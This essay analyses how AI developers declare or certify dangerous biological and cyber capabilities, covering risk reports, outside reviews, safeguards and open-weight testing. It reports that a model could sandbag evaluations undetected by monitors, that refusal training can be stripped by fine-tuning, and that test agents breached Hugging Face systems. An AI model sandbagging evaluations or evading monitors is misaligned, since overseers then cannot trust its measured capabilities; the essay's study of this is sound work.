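The day before that filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These statements are compatible with the prospectus, which relied on what the company expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. Basing the declaration on a forecast makes sense for this hazard, because by the time a benchmark shows that research has sped up, the faster research has already happened.

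It is less clear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. Much of the plan for this threshold was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company had finished one part in October, an automated system for finding jailbreaks that it compared with the efforts of its bug-bounty participants. Anthropic must also get outside review of heavily redacted risk reports once it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, but it has said that Mythos 5.2 has not. In the prospectus, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

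### Who checks the risk reports

Outsiders have reviewed several of the reports anyway. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Under the old policy, readers would have had only the company's own verdict.

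The terms of review have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact their work but did neither. METR had much fuller access, including staff interviews, for its study of research speed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors.

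That reason is legitimate, and Verrecchia's model of disclosure would predict it, since proof costs more when rivals can learn from it. Anthropic has to reveal that it made each redaction, so readers know that something is missing. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would assume that the missing parts are unfavourable. Here a third party, METR, has read them and given its own estimate, which is better than an assumption, but the public has to trust it.

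Since April 2026, the policy has also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors, request a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time.

### Candour, or a lower price for not knowing

The favourable reading of version 3.0 is that Anthropic stopped claiming precision it lacked. A rule that requires showing how far a model is from a threshold works only if someone can measure that distance, and by 2026 the company could not. It could have defined the later safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but says it chose not to because that would have undermined the point of the policy. Anthropic has since published some embarrassing facts in its risk reports, including the classifier gap and a disagreement with METR.

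A critic would say that when Anthropic was unsure whether a model was dangerous, it used to have to add safeguards, and now it only has to write a few paragraphs about the doubt. SaferAI's 2024 complaint applies more strongly to a policy that asks for strong arguments and no longer lists the controls that future models will need. Anthropic replies that fixed lists proved too rigid. It also argues, more broadly, that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

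The critics' reading doesn't fit the record on known biological weapons, where Anthropic has kept the safeguards it adopted for Opus 4 and has committed to maintaining or improving them. It fits rather well for the higher thresholds. Anthropic kept its existing biological safeguards while unsure about CB-2, and treated an estimate of 1.97 as below 2. Its argument about careless rivals explains why it might not want to strengthen safeguards whenever it can't rule out a threshold, as it once had to, but doesn't show that it would still have to.

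The argument also depends on how much a developer gives up by being cautious, and Anthropic soon supplied some evidence. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the time would go into security and alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he called six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half the lead.

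Waiting for proof would take far longer than the delay. About eight months passed between the first session of the wet-lab trial and the publication of its results, more than five times as long. No developer in such a race will hold back a model for that long to earn a certificate, so the realistic alternative is to declare that the model may have dangerous capabilities and add safeguards.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. Withholding a product is the most expensive of the five responses open to a firm that can't prove a hazard absent, because an unreleased model earns nothing from the public. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. The company's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, though they had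 been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons.

Amodei presented both steps as voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete halt to AI development, partly because Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But it called for laws that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic had followed much the same rule until February, when it decided that it could no longer promise to follow it on its own.

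## OpenAI and Google: do the declarations still tell models apart?

When Anthropic declared in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, its two main rivals were offering strong models without such a declaration. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but each company had placed its model below the biological threshold in its own framework. Neither therefore had to add the safeguards required above that threshold.

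### Cheap claims of absence

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in 2025 that no public evidence supported those decisions. He didn't know of any transparent test that ruled out the models being over the threshold, though he didn't claim that they probably were, and he put the chance for o3, tested with good elicitation, at perhaps 35 per cent. The closest thing to such a test was Anthropic's trial of weapon planning, which had cleared Claude Sonnet 4, but nobody had run it on o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had also published too little about the trial for outsiders to judge it, so Greenblatt extended his criticism to Sonnet 4, although he thought Anthropic had tested better than the other companies.

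He wanted companies to state how unsure they were, ideally with a number, and to let outside experts with no stake in the result check their reasoning. He would also have been satisfied if companies had published far more about the tests, but they worry that the details would help attackers. Publicly admitting that a model may help with weapons might also lead people to try using it for that. A developer could avoid this by reporting its doubts privately to an outside body, which could then decide what to publish.

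If Greenblatt's estimate was about right, OpenAI could not have cleared o3 under a rule that required proof of absence. But OpenAI wrote its own rule and judged its own evidence. In the decision rule *D* > *K*/*q* + *mL*, the cost of testing, *K*, was whatever the company chose to spend. The expected penalty, *mL*, was close to zero because no outsider could show that a claim of absence was false. The cost of declaring, *D*, was high for a company that had not yet built its safeguards. A company in that position will certify whenever it can, and the public gets too few warnings, as Ho and Berg feared.

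### OpenAI starts to declare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two main levels of dangerous capability. In biology, a model at "High" could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm with a known pathogen, and a model at "Critical" could help an expert create a new one. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical in cybersecurity also needs them during development.

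On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its user. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice meaningful help. Anthropic had reasoned the same way two months earlier. The decision also required less additional work than it would have in the spring, because OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards in June, when it said its models were approaching the threshold.

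Those safeguards have since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biology and chemistry, and passes those it flags to a slower AI system. This second system checks the model's answers against a list of threats and blocks the dangerous answers. OpenAI can ban users who keep trying to get them. The safeguards also block some help that honest scientists want, such as fixing a failed experiment on a respiratory virus, unless the scientists belong to an organisation that OpenAI has vetted.

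OpenAI first adopted this precaution for one product. It kept largely the same approach for later models in the series, including GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels and places an alert threshold below each one. Under the 2024 version, if a model reached an alert threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or add further steps such as more precise tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the areas covered as weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with a more exploratory approach to AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

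In August 2025 Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policy documents, reports that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, and that Google kept its safeguards active.

Google can therefore say that a model is close enough to the critical level to worry about but that it still thinks the model is below it, which OpenAI's two levels don't allow. That is more informative than "we could not rule it out". But a developer that has raised an alert can keep judging each new model to be just short of the critical level, and outsiders would find that judgement as hard to check as the ones Greenblatt criticised.

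The danger is smaller if an alert also creates duties. Google DeepMind (2025) said it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. These trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google also raised its security standard for models that people might misuse. The more safeguards Google applies at the lower level, the less it gains by denying that a model has reached the higher one.

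### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings show that a precautionary declaration can be temporary. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

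The announcement imposed immediate duties on OpenAI, which isolated its testing environments, encrypted the model's parameters more strongly and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

Testing continued, and 25 days later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the threshold. A public benchmark of exploits was no longer useful, because Astra scored 100 per cent and OpenAI suspected that it had memorised some of the flaws from its training data. The company built a new set from flaws disclosed after that data ended. Its experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual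 defences. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those results to justify staying at High, but it chose the more burdensome reading.

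In cybersecurity, OpenAI needed less than four weeks to replace doubt with a finding, because testers can safely carry out the dangerous act itself. A laboratory can let a model attack a copy of a real browser, then report the flaws to the browser's maker. Testers in biology have to use proxies. OpenAI took 16 months to change its wording there from "treat as" to "meet", and the evidence behind the change is much less direct.

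Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, although it had begun some of the pauses earlier, after agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might wrongly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI also tested Astra on writing working demonstrations of software flaws, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. The ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 92 per cent with the access OpenAI grants approved defenders. A Critical rating may also attract customers who want the most capable security tool, but few companies would accept such delays and restrictions just for the publicity.

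### The ratings compared

The table gives OpenAI's ratings for nine models. It lists a rating as precautionary if OpenAI said it was treating the model as High, and as affirmed if OpenAI said the model met the threshold. This difference is partly in the wording, since a company may "treat" a model as High while privately having little doubt that it meets the threshold. The table bases GPT-6 Astra's biology rating on the level of safeguards OpenAI applied.

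| Model and release | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, precautionary | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July 2026 | High, precautionary | High, precautionary | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High, by its safeguards | Critical, affirmed (precautionary in August) | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | High, precautionary | High, precautionary | Below High |
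| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High, affirmed | Critical, affirmed | High, affirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | High, affirmed | Critical, affirmed | Below High |

The biology ratings in the first column fit the hypothesis of blanket declarations. All nine models have the same level, so the rating doesn't distinguish GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI built to be fast and cheap, from GPT-6.2 Astra. As defined earlier, *r* and *s* are both one.

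The other columns don't fit the hypothesis. In cybersecurity, the nine models fall into three levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that Sol and Terra could find flaws and build parts of an exploit but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by themselves, though Astra later could. OpenAI once seemed to be heading for a blanket rule here too. Before it rated any model High in cybersecurity, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach that level. But it used this assumption to prepare, and kept testing.

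Only GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High in self-improvement. OpenAI released it together with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms that the company put Sol below High. OpenAI would hardly have separated two models released on the same day if it were declaring out of habit. It had also separated models by evidence in September, when GPT-6 Astra solved 78 per cent of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which was below the company's indicative threshold for High.

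Biology is different partly because OpenAI has already built the safeguards. When it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it reused the set it had built for GPT-5.6, as it had for some updates in August. In the earlier example, testing is worthwhile only if *D* is above 30, so a company that can extend its existing safeguards to the next model, with a *D* of only 5, will declare without testing first. Unlike a cheap warning, the extended safeguards still give the public some protection.

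OpenAI gave the three GPT-5.6 models the same ratings, but said it had adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. Sol and Terra came with activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal signals and pause an answer that may be about to turn harmful. OpenAI did not list these classifiers for Luna. An outsider who wants to know which of the three OpenAI considers most dangerous would learn more from the list of safeguards than from the ratings.

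### Did the models really cross the biological threshold?

The models may all have the same biology rating because they are all above the threshold. Experts average about 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, while GPT-6 Astra scored 58 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61. The recent flagships also have similar scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test on human pathogens (66.5 per cent against 65.9) and clearly higher on one on highly specialised biology (67.6 against 61.6). If several models are about equally capable, giving them the same rating is accurate.

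This explanation is less certain for the small models. The nearest public comparison is a benchmark of professional health questions, which doesn't measure dangerous skills. Luna, a cheap model, scored 55.7 on it in July 2026, and Sol scored 60.5. GPT-5, the best model OpenAI was selling in August 2025, soon after the company declared ChatGPT agent High, scored 46.2. It would have been odd for OpenAI to put Luna below High when it had already applied that level to ChatGPT agent, an older and probably weaker system.

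High benchmark scores can't establish uplift. The wet-lab trial found at most modest help from the models of mid-2025, so the declaration for ChatGPT agent may have been a false alarm. The models of late 2026 give better advice, and judging from proxies, it is more likely than not that the best of them meet the High threshold. OpenAI's firmer wording doesn't seem to come from much stronger evidence, however. In November the company determined that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the threshold, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly. OpenAI gave the biology and cyber ratings in a single sentence, so "meet" may reflect its confidence about cybersecurity more than new findings in biology.

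Real capability and the ease of declaring a model High probably both contributed to OpenAI's ratings. The models improved until most of them deserved the rating, and by then OpenAI had little reason to find out which of the smaller ones didn't. Separating the two causes would require seeing how the company rates a model that is plainly weak in biology. It can still reach a negative verdict, as it did in August 2025 when it placed gpt-oss, an open-weight model, below High.

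### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

If every model gets the same rating, the important difference between them is whether their safeguards work. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra to examine its abilities and safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the testing schedule.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
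|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It reports preliminary findings to OpenAI |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio tested several variants of the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards, which showed what the model could do. Another was trained to refuse dangerous requests but ran without the classifiers around it. The rest had the full protections customers would encounter. Testing only the full version would have shown that it refused, but not whether the refusals came from the model's training or the classifiers.

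SecureBio saw no distinct step up in the model's biological capability. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and slightly higher on human pathogens, but lower on two other tests of biological knowledge. In a test of whether an agent can get past companies' screening of DNA orders, the unguarded variant scored 69.8 per cent, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8.

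The same screening test exposed a weakness in the safeguards. With the classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1 per cent of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still explained how to evade the screening. This is only partly safer, because the user could apply the same method to the original sequence. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test.

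Customers would not have encountered the weakness in ordinary use, because every version with full safeguards refused throughout. It still mattered because an attacker may find a prompt that gets past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch some of them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's own refusals are the next defence. If they fail in 98 cases out of 100, the company depends almost entirely on the classifiers, even if it believes it has a second layer of protection.

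The repair took about a week, which is impressive but also a reason for caution. SecureBio confirmed it with the same test that had revealed the problem, and a variant that OpenAI had adjusted to refuse the requests in that test might still help with similar ones phrased differently. SecureBio's other tests reduce that worry but don't remove it.

The 18 days from access to final report were enough to find a missing safeguard, but another wet-lab trial with novices would have taken much longer. Outside testers who have a few weeks before a release can therefore do more useful work testing the safeguards than testing whether the model crosses the threshold.

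### More effort on safeguards, and harder questions about capability

OpenAI's spending has moved in that direction. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 A100-hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $1.4 million, not far below the $1.9 million spent on the wet-lab trial. One part of the search for GPT-6 Astra used another 200,000 hours. Four private companies also attacked Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

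When a tester breaks the safeguards, the company has something to repair, whereas another high score on a saturated threshold test, such as the one in virology, no longer changes what the company does. Safeguard tests also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, such as those from ordinary biology students. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless ones, nearly five times the earlier model's 1 per cent.

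OpenAI still measures capability. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for High and for Critical in biology. Much of the new work concerns Critical, where it is still an open question whether the model reaches the threshold, and a finding that it does would bring new duties. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to decide which obstacles an expert with a new pathogen would face and how to test for them.

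Some of these tests still give reassuring results. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to design DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins, and compared its designs with those of a free, fairly simple program. The model won 11 per cent of the time, well below OpenAI's warning level of 90 per cent. Developers once had similarly comfortable margins for novices. But OpenAI plans to drop the test, because another computer model scores the designs and nobody checks them in a laboratory. A high score might only show that the model had learned to repeat the scorer's mistakes.

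The replacement tests are more realistic but harder to interpret. In one, the research firm Sequitur had GPT-6.2 Astra run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovering from its own errors. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for a worrying result. In another, two experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to try to get new ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They judged it weak at combining known concepts into anything new.

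Two experts using minimal prompts can't rule out much, because they were imitating an attacker without specialised knowledge, while the Critical threshold is about experts, who would know what to ask. Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in biology but says he is not confident, partly because the model may be deliberately underperforming in tests. He has some reason to worry, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in an evaluation, could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI saw this only when it pushed the model to evade the monitors, but anyone who claims in future that a model is below Critical will have to address the possibility.

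## Open-weight models: when a developer pays to show absence

OpenAI can concede that GPT-6.2 Astra may help with biological weapons and still sell it, because the model runs on the company's own computers. Its classifiers check each conversation, and its staff can ban a user or repair a weak safeguard within days. A developer loses these controls with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. If it suspects such a model has a dangerous capability, it can look for evidence that the capability is absent, publish the weights with a warning, or withhold them.

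### What stays with the weights

A few safeguards remain after a model's weights are published, but most are weak. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer of open-weight models. The model will still refuse dangerous requests as it was trained to, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo this. Most attackers wouldn't have to do this themselves, because one skilled team can remove the refusals and publish the modified model. A developer can also release a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model can switch it off.

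Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because a little extra training can't restore knowledge the model never had. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences available, although a user can still give the model a document containing the missing information.

A developer can also release a model in stages. In August 2026 Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. The delay lets defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers have the model. It helps less against biological weapons, because developing a new vaccine takes far longer than a staged release.

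Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for others. They also want developers to measure the most dangerous version someone could make from the weights, rather than the released version. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, they recommend restricted access instead of full publication.

A developer that follows such a rule has a strong reason to test. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for any model at High, the level at which it could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI could not install those safeguards on a published model, so a finding of High would block the release. Suppose the release is worth 500 to the company, on the invented scale where a test costs 10 and each certificate carries an expected penalty of 10. Testing is then worthwhile under the decision rule *D* > *K*/*q* + *mL* if the model has a better than 1 in 49 chance of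 passing. A developer that has made no such promise can publish anyway, so its *D* may be close to zero.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusal rates measure only the released version. The team at OpenAI instead acted as attackers and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could.

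The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. It then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. The team assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. For comparison, the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 per processor-hour.

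The table compares the biology version with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and with o3, OpenAI's own closed model.

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | Above | Below | About level with all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Above most individual experts, below their most common answers | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
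| Errors in published laboratory methods | Below the median expert | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | Below an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio ran four more tests. The biology version's average score was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1's. The hacking version barely improved on the original, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

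OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High in biology and cybersecurity even after this training, which is a certification of absence. It also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. This second conclusion would justify a release even if the capability were present, provided that others had already made it available.

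### Was gpt-oss below the threshold?

The best evidence for the first claim is that the model was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory methods. Novices in the lab need that kind of help, and failing a proxy test after serious elicitation is good evidence that a model lacks the capability. The wet-lab trial later supported the claim too, since the leading closed models of that summer gave novices at most modest help.

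But OpenAI compared the model with experts, while the High threshold is about novices, who could gain a good deal from an adviser less skilled than an expert. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having been right to place o3 below High, which Greenblatt questioned.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers called highly urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing failed experiments, and it built the test on unpublished methods because the model might have been trained on the published ones.

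The company turned down three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in places and expected little gain.
- They wanted to drop the test on published methods because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- They wanted to know how much an open-weight model adds when it answers the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said closed models rarely refuse its harmless proxy questions, so the result would reveal little.

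The second refusal helped OpenAI's case, since gpt-oss did badly on that test. That refusal probably didn't decide the outcome, because gpt-oss also fell short on the newer test. The third refusal matters more, since an attacker may want an open-weight model precisely because it will answer, and harmless proxy questions can't measure that advantage.

A certificate for an open-weight model also has to remain valid after release. If someone finds a better way to get dangerous help from o3, OpenAI can tighten that model's safeguards, but it can't recall gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

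They did find indirect evidence that restoring the removed biology data would achieve little. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and the two models had similar biology scores. That is mildly reassuring about attackers who retrain the model, but it also suggests that the cut gave little or no protection. The result doesn't contradict Tse and colleagues' optimism about filtering, because a model trained on half as much biology can still learn most of it.

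The first claim was probably right for 2025. OpenAI published far more evidence for it than Greenblatt could find for o3, and it let outsiders criticise the method before release.

### How much did it add?

The second claim became easier to make while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the biology version of gpt-oss generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with its biology version. The two new models strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

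Nobody had shown that the rival models were safe, and Ho and Berg had found no sign of published biological testing from Alibaba or DeepSeek. OpenAI didn't retrain those models for harm either. Wallace and colleagues note that this underestimates what attackers could do with them, so the comparison erred on the side of overstating the risk gpt-oss added. But it didn't establish how dangerous the existing models were, and if one of them was already above the threshold, matching it would not be reassuring.

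Test scores also don't measure convenience. DeepSeek R1 has 685 billion parameters, which at one byte each would require nine processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Gpt-oss-120b fits on one. Two models can give equally good advice even if many more people can run one than the other. Wallace and colleagues recognise that ease of use could matter, but they compared only scores.

The argument is weakest when developers use it repeatedly. If each company may release any model only slightly better than the best public one, every release raises the baseline for the next, and the help available can grow severalfold without any company taking a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. But they also recommend lighter checks for models well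 below the closed frontier, and such a model in late 2026 may be stronger than anything on sale in 2025, so limiting the cumulative increase would depend on their fixed red lines.

OpenAI's first claim supplied that fixed limit for gpt-oss, but such a claim gets harder to make as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued. OpenAI has since applied the High level to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheapest closed models. If it wanted to publish the weights of a similar model now, it would struggle to show that the capability was absent and could only compare the model with what others had released. Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3 in this way in 2026.

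### A warning about models already released

The Shanghai AI Laboratory came close to issuing a general warning in July 2025. It tested 18 models from seven developers, 13 of which had public weights, and sorted the results into three zones. Green means routine deployment is acceptable, yellow means stronger safeguards and controlled deployment are needed, and red means development or deployment should stop.

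No model reached the red zone, but for biological and chemical risks, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. The laboratory tested whether the models could find mistakes in biological methods, what they knew about dangerous biology and chemistry, and whether they would refuse to share that knowledge. It cautioned that any firmer claim would need a detailed study of how someone might use the models to cause harm.

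The laboratory's declarations were not automatic, since it found that none of the 18 models crossed its yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, and only a few did for self-replication. The line is also an early warning, set below the level at which harm becomes intolerable, so the verdict is compatible with OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was below High.

The warning had little practical effect on the 13 open-weight models, because nobody can control the deployment of a model that people have already downloaded. The laboratory had made none of the models, so it lost no sales by issuing the warning, and the warning placed no duties on the companies that had made them.

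In February 2026 the laboratory updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) with new results on five risks: hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The update included no new results on biology or chemistry, so it did not settle the doubt. The laboratory has not abandoned the subject, since the framework it published with Concordia AI that July includes red lines for biological threats.

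### What developers published in late 2026

Three strong open-weight models appeared between October and December 2026, and their developers publicised hacking and coding much more than biology.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and promised in its launch post to release the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had first reduced the model's hacking ability, amid growing fear of AI-powered attacks. It did so by cutting hacking data, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) calls the company's account of the reduction unusually frank for a launch post and describes most of the rest of the post as a list of benchmark gains.

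Moonshot's step resembles what some firms did under Proposition 65, when they changed a product instead of labelling it. The step probably has limited effect, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Leaving data out of the later training can't remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

Mistral, a French company, opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and released the weights on the 29th, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Mistral announced that the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models. The refusal rate is useful to a business that runs the model unaltered, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. Gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions about biological threats because it refused them all, and it beat the experts after OpenAI trained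 it to stop refusing.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December with results on coding, office work, speed and cost (Amazon, 2026). The company knows how to test for biological risk because it had already run a large uplift study on an unreleased model.

None of the three companies featured a biology result, or a warning about biology, prominently in its launch. They may still have run tests, since developers often put such results in a separate technical document, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and Amazon has published a model card for Ergo. But a reader who saw only the launch coverage would learn which model writes the best code without learning whether anyone had tested if it could help with weapons.

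On Amazon's internal software test, the open-weight models Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.4 and 58.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which belongs to a series that OpenAI has generally treated as High in biology, scored 55.3. Coding scores don't measure biological skill, but these results make it hard to assume that the strongest open-weight models are far below the threshold.

A developer unsure whether its model has dangerous capabilities can say nothing about them. An American baker doesn't have this option with sesame, because leaving it off the label comes close to certifying that the bread contains none. A developer that releases a model without mentioning biology hasn't claimed that the model lacks dangerous biological capabilities, so nobody can hold the developer to that claim.

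Customers are unlikely to push developers to prove that a model is safe or warn that it may not be. Grossman's buyer assumes the worst about a seller who says nothing because the buyer will have to eat the apples. A company choosing a coding model won't be the victim if a stranger uses the same weights to plan an attack, so it has little reason to pay more for proof or to avoid a developer that offers none. OpenAI paid for its tests because its own framework made it harder to release a model without proof. A developer without such a framework can say nothing, which saves the cost of testing and avoids the bad publicity of a warning, unless a law requires it to test or warn.

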